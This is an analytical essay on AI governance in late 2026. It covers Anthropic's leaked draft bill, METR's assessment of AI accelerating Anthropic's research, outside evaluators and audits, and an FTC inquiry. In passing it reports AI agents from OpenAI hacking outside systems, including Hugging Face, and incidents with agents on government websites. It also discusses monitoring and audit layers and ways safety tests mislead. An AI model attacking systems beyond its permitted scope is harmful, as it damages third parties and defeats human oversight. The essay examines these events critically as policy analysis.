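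Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied, correctly, that the figures came from California law. He said the wording on preemption had been "not precise enough" and would change. He added that the draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. Mowshowitz welcomed that as a big improvement, because the summer's incidents had happened before or outside any public release. Cimino also said that the bill left in place export controls, which the government had used in June to take Claude Fable 5 off the market.

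Anthropic had reasons to fear a flexible power to block models. The Pentagon had banned the company in February, and the June suspension had cut off all its newest models for nearly three weeks over a jailbreak Anthropic considered minor. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought that even someone who took safety seriously might weaken those powers if they distrusted the president. He called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than anything other frontier developers had offered. But distrust of the president explains the role of the courts much better than it explains evaluators who certify themselves. Bullock expected these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

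David Sacks criticised the same bill as too broad. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. He is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes whom the rules would bind using the scope in Anthropic's framework, under which a company would also need $500 million in revenue from AI or a research budget of $1 billion, which would exclude most start-ups.

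The draft would therefore do little to keep out newcomers, but it would protect the companies it covers fairly well. They would face one set of rules instead of several and could choose their evaluators, and an order to stop would have to go through a court. The draft is the strongest evidence so far for the view that Anthropic's commercial interests shape what it asks of government. It also contradicts the condition on preemption that Anthropic had published four months earlier. It doesn't meet the stricter definition of regulatory capture, because it changed no policy. Anthropic began to retreat within days of the leak.

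### Washington loses patience

Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, and dismissed the people calling for a slowdown as "negative forces". In September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the main AI companies, but he did not ask Congress for a law. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects remarks in which Sacks was more careful than the president about the danger itself. In 2025 he had called loss of control a legitimate worry, but said that Anthropic exaggerated it beyond any evidence. That was a fair challenge when he made it, but OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face by August 2026, when he mocked proposals for testing before release as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

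Other politicians had tired of the executives. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that even officials who favoured AI wished its leaders would stop talking and build safe products. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said that nobody could trust billionaires to make decisions about safety. These reactions suggest that if the companies had been using fear to win over Washington, they were not succeeding.

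Administration officials criticized Amodei for attending a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning the incidents involving government websites. Anthropic told officials about them on Thursday, October 8, and published a blog post on Friday evening, when companies often release news they hope people will miss. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews.

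Anthropic may well have needed the time. Still, it had spent September warning about rogue agents in general without publicly mentioning these, which were its own. If it had wanted to frighten people as much as possible, it would have announced them at once. A company about to sell shares might prefer to discuss a danger shared by the whole industry rather than its own incidents. The episode is therefore evidence against the theory that developers exaggerate every risk, and for the theory that they choose which risks to discuss.

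Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its election campaign on AI, though its reasons aren't known. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

On November 30 the companies renewed their calls for limits on AI development. In the second part of his essay, Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments and audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one, and authority for the government to block training as well as releases. These proposals went well beyond the bill Anthropic circulated in October. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should have to prove their safeguards work before each new step. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation".

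Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs and makers of small custom models can't. That would be a good objection to a law that applied to every model, but the pause would mainly affect companies whose models are already good enough to help build their successors, not a firm adapting a small model for an insurer. A 90-day pause for everyone does help the leader, because nobody can use that time to overtake it. But the leader also loses the advantage of using the best model to develop the next one, and in late 2026 Anthropic was among the few companies that had much of that advantage.

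## October to December 2026: how governments weigh developers' risk claims

Under Amodei's November proposals, governments could block the training or release of a frontier model. To use that power well, officials would have to judge developers' claims about danger, and in late 2026 most of what they knew about the models still came from developers. A company tests its model against the thresholds in its safety framework and publishes the result in a system card or a longer risk report. A government can then accept the result, check it or ignore it.

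### A claim about AI that builds AI

Anthropic's claims about the speed of its own research went through these stages during 2026. The company's framework has a threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI research, because faster research leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. The acceleration is hard to measure, since no company can rerun a year without AI to see how much slower its research would have been.

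In its February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey, among other evidence, to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on material it hadn't published. Officials who had only the public version would therefore have had poor grounds for accepting the conclusion, even though it was probably right.

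The August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. It also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but most readers would take it to mean something lower. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

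METR published that review on November 5 with a larger study, for which it spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the study's main result, that the models' scores on Anthropic's own index of ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and thought AI accounted for most of it.

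Whether AI has doubled the speed of research therefore depends on how much of the increase is attributed to AI. If AI caused just over half of the extra 0.9, it multiplied the speed by about 1.5. If AI caused all of it, the multiplier is 1.9, and the interval is too wide to distinguish that from 2. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' study and Anthropic's framework and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Because informed people can interpret this threshold differently, Anthropic has a lot of room to decide when it applies.

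Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The growth rate of scores had not quite doubled. The two figures measure different things, since a company can write code 12 times as fast and still have to wait for chips. But the gap is a good reason not to treat even honest insiders' impressions as measurements.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of the assessment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and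 would give competitors a road map. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell how much each contributed, because Anthropic would make the same redactions to protect a trade secret as to keep dangerous information from spreading.

No American law limits how fast AI may improve AI. If Anthropic crosses its own threshold, it must do what its framework prescribes, so the framework's legal status matters a great deal.

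### How company policies became legal duties

The safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2023, and that sixteen companies promised in Seoul, soon became part of official rules. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice, finished in July 2025, agree to send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They must cover four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but each company defines its own levels of risk. California's SB 53 and New York's rewritten RAISE Act also require a framework.

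Governments thus adopted a kind of document that companies had invented and mostly let the companies decide what went in it, much as Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described. But in 2023 nobody else had a workable plan for deciding when a model was too dangerous, and officials would probably have got detailed thresholds wrong if they had written them themselves.

The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its framework's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, which took effect on February 24, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks. The law requires a company to follow its framework but lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version with an explanation within 30 days. A regulator therefore can't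 punish a developer for withdrawing a promise before breaking it.

Anthropic had an argument for the change. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and nobody is safer. A person who sincerely feared AI could believe this. But the new policy is least likely to produce a pause when the race is close, which is also when companies have most reason to cut corners. It makes the framework a description of what the company currently intends, and officials who rely on one need to know how easily it can change. (Anthropic did delay its next model by six weeks later in the year, so the rewrite did not stop it from slowing down by choice.)

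### What outside checkers can see and publish

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. She also describes a November paper in which Anthropic's researchers listed ways such tests mislead. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets an excellent score on refusals, though a desperate person may need a kinder answer. A model may also refuse a single request but agree after several harmless-looking follow-up questions. Developers use AI models to mark the answers, and the marking models can favour models from the same company. A system card can therefore report every score accurately and still mislead readers about how safe a model is.

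AISI and CAISI are the most experienced government testers. They can test a closed model before its release only if the developer agrees, as Anthropic did when AISI confirmed Mythos's hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Testers don't need the developer's help with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI tested several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and concluded that they trailed American models in performance and security. That result suited the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and also promotes American AI abroad, so a government tester may have interests of its own.

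The European Commission has much stronger powers than California, which relies mainly on companies' own reports. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the safety rules or giving officials misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, or 900 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. To use these powers, the Commission still needs staff who know what to ask for.

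On October 15, Anthropic announced a different kind of check. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public but can't reveal the redacted material.

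Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. Anthropic became more open during the talks, but gave the resulting terms only to METR. It is setting up three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that worked on the MIT classroom exercise, started at that level. As of October, it needed the company's permission to publish its review of the August risk report's chemical and biological chapter, which covers the danger that first alarmed senators.

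Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outsiders to share "reasoned conclusions" about information it can't release, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that the company wouldn't be able to silence the evaluators. That seems right about METR's conclusions but not about the evidence behind them, as the November study shows, although that study was done under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. Reports from the embedded team will show whether Anthropic's narrower right to redact makes much difference.

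The White House chose a lighter approach. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that created no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess it, and give the results to an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

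The companies and the administration's AI task force met again on December 3 to set dates, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, so the auditors would start work up to a month before they had standards to audit against. The companies also "will aim" to have had their board committees meet by January 31.

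| | Access | Publication | Who pays | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | What developers agree to share, and any open-weight model | The governments decide, and AISI often keeps results private | Taxpayers | None |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself if needed | The Commission decides, but must protect trade secrets | Taxpayers | Demands for information, orders and large fines |
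| California under SB 53 | Companies' reports and summaries | Companies publish their frameworks and can redact secrets | Companies pay for their own reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| METR inside Anthropic | Nearly what Anthropic's risk staff see | METR decides, after narrow redactions that it can dispute | METR's donors | None |
| Auditors under the accord | For each company and its auditor to settle | Reports go to a committee of the company's board | The company | None |

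Of the bodies that check developers' claims, METR has the best access but no power to demand it, while the Commission has the most power but has to know what to request. It would be better to combine the two through a law giving evaluators the access METR has at Anthropic, because a developer then couldn't end the arrangement after an embarrassing report.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to, and free use of, their models. METR relies on donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed its pilot study and made it slower to contest redactions.

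Governments also rely on the same few experts. METR partners with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so agreement among the three would not be fully independent.

### How much an audit can promise

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale in January that would help officials compare these arrangements. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident an audit allows people to be. At level 1, the best available at the time, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 need methods that don't yet exist. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

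Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. METR's position inside Anthropic looks like an attempt at level 2, but even a very good audit in 2026 can't prove that a developer has hidden nothing. Officials who ask for an independent audit should know whether it will test the company's claims or mostly repeat them.

They also want audits to cover models that companies use only internally, and to expire when circumstances change. In its review of Anthropic's August report, for example, METR assessed the models as of July 15, but the review appeared 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models, so a finding of low risk could be correct for the July models and already out of date when published.

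To stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, the plan includes standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. It would also create a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. Several of the authors work at METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which evaluate models and would presumably get more work if governments adopted the plan. That is a reason to check it for favours to existing evaluators, as Yandle would, and the proposed accreditation scheme could keep out new ones. But most of the plan's safeguards would restrict auditors, and Anthropic's leaked October bill, which let evaluators certify themselves, contained far fewer of them.

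### Safety statements as possible deception

A regulator can also ask whether a developer told the truth, without deciding how dangerous its model is. On September 30 a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

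The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for allegedly misleading users about their control over personal information. AI developers also make promises in their published safety frameworks, and a developer that ignored its own framework could face a similar case. State consumer-protection laws include similar bans. In the eight states' case against OpenAI, a judge may have to compare what the company said about its safeguards with what its agents did.

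Investigators in such cases can demand internal records, which would help to answer questions about motive that can't be settled from speeches. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Emails could confirm that report and show whether the company's public assurances matched what its leaders knew.

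This approach is better at catching false reassurance than exaggerated warnings. A customer who wrongly believes a product is safe may buy it, get hurt and complain. Customers injured by an exaggerated warning about extinction are harder to find, although investors might object if a company invented dangerous abilities to make its product look powerful. The approach also gives companies a reason to promise less, because nobody can accuse a developer of breaking a pledge it never made. Officials who want specific safety commitments need laws that require those commitments and penalize companies for breaking them.

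### The evidence that reaches officials in writing

Some claims reach government through public comments, which researchers can study. A US agency planning a new rule must generally invite comments from anyone and consider them. Critics have worried about "information capture", in which well-funded companies overwhelm officials with so much technical material that nobody else can compete.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this. They found 40 federal requests for comment that were strongly related to AI and led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These requests drew 13,698 comments. The researchers kept 2,664 after removing comments shorter than two pages, near-duplicates from organised campaigns and unusable files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked the results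 against a hand-marked sample, and sorted the commenters into six groups. They then compared the groups using statistical models that controlled for comment length.

Businesses cited less than every other group except private individuals. For a comment of typical length, the model predicts about four citations from a business and nearly ten from a university. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than individual companies did.

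That is the opposite of what information capture predicts, and Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies achieve it through public comments alone. They add that companies which ask for "evidence-based" policy should supply more evidence. But the 709 business comments came from companies of every kind, and frontier developers can have written only a small share of them. Counting citations also doesn't measure their quality. A developer's most important evidence is often an unpublished test, which it would describe in a private briefing rather than a public comment. The study is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic persuades officials, even though it is good evidence about public comments.

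Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Just over half of 779 commenters did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and only ten were businesses. The researchers state in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their figures don't support this. Of the research papers that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. Businesses stand out more narrowly, in that 64% of the papers they cited from their own researchers had not yet gone through peer review.

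Even a well-supported comment may change little. In an analysis of 854 federal rules described by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to show a court that they read it.

The International AI Safety Report shows officials which of its sources come from AI companies. Thirty countries backed the report after the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the panel of independent experts who write it. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, an asterisk in the reference list marks any source that an AI company published, and any preprint if at least half its authors worked for one. A minister's adviser can quickly check whether a claim about biological weapons comes from a system card or a university.

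The asterisk shows where a source came from, but the panel still has to judge whether the source is right. The rule misses some kinds of influence. *Frontier AI Regulation* would carry no asterisk, although a third of its authors have company affiliations. The rule also doesn't cover who paid for a study. Bengio, the panel's chair, has argued publicly for strong action on AI, but the countries involved nominated their own experts to advise on the text. The panel named the choice governments face between acting too early and acting too late the "evidence dilemma".

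### Two ways to get it wrong

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Judging by METR's study two months later, sceptics who rejected this claim because Anthropic's share sale was approaching were probably mistaken.

Many well-informed people had also expected a smaller acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that the team at METR did not anticipate a substantial one, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their surprise surprised Mowshowitz, since people inside the companies had been talking about such an acceleration for some time. METR's check used Anthropic's data and index of ability, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, but the check is still far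 better evidence than an essay by the chief executive.

Senators made the opposite mistake in July 2023, when they treated Anthropic's unpublished study of biological weapons as an established result, although they could not check it. Amodei may well have described the study honestly, but no trial had confirmed his forecast about beginners by the end of the period it covered. The senators' error did little harm only because Congress passed no law based on the study.

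The senators could have had Amodei's claim checked rather than simply believing or ignoring it. Anthropic had offered them a private briefing, and they could have asked for a government scientist to attend and read the full study. The scientist could have found out in an afternoon whether the study compared the model with an ordinary web search, and told the senators without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
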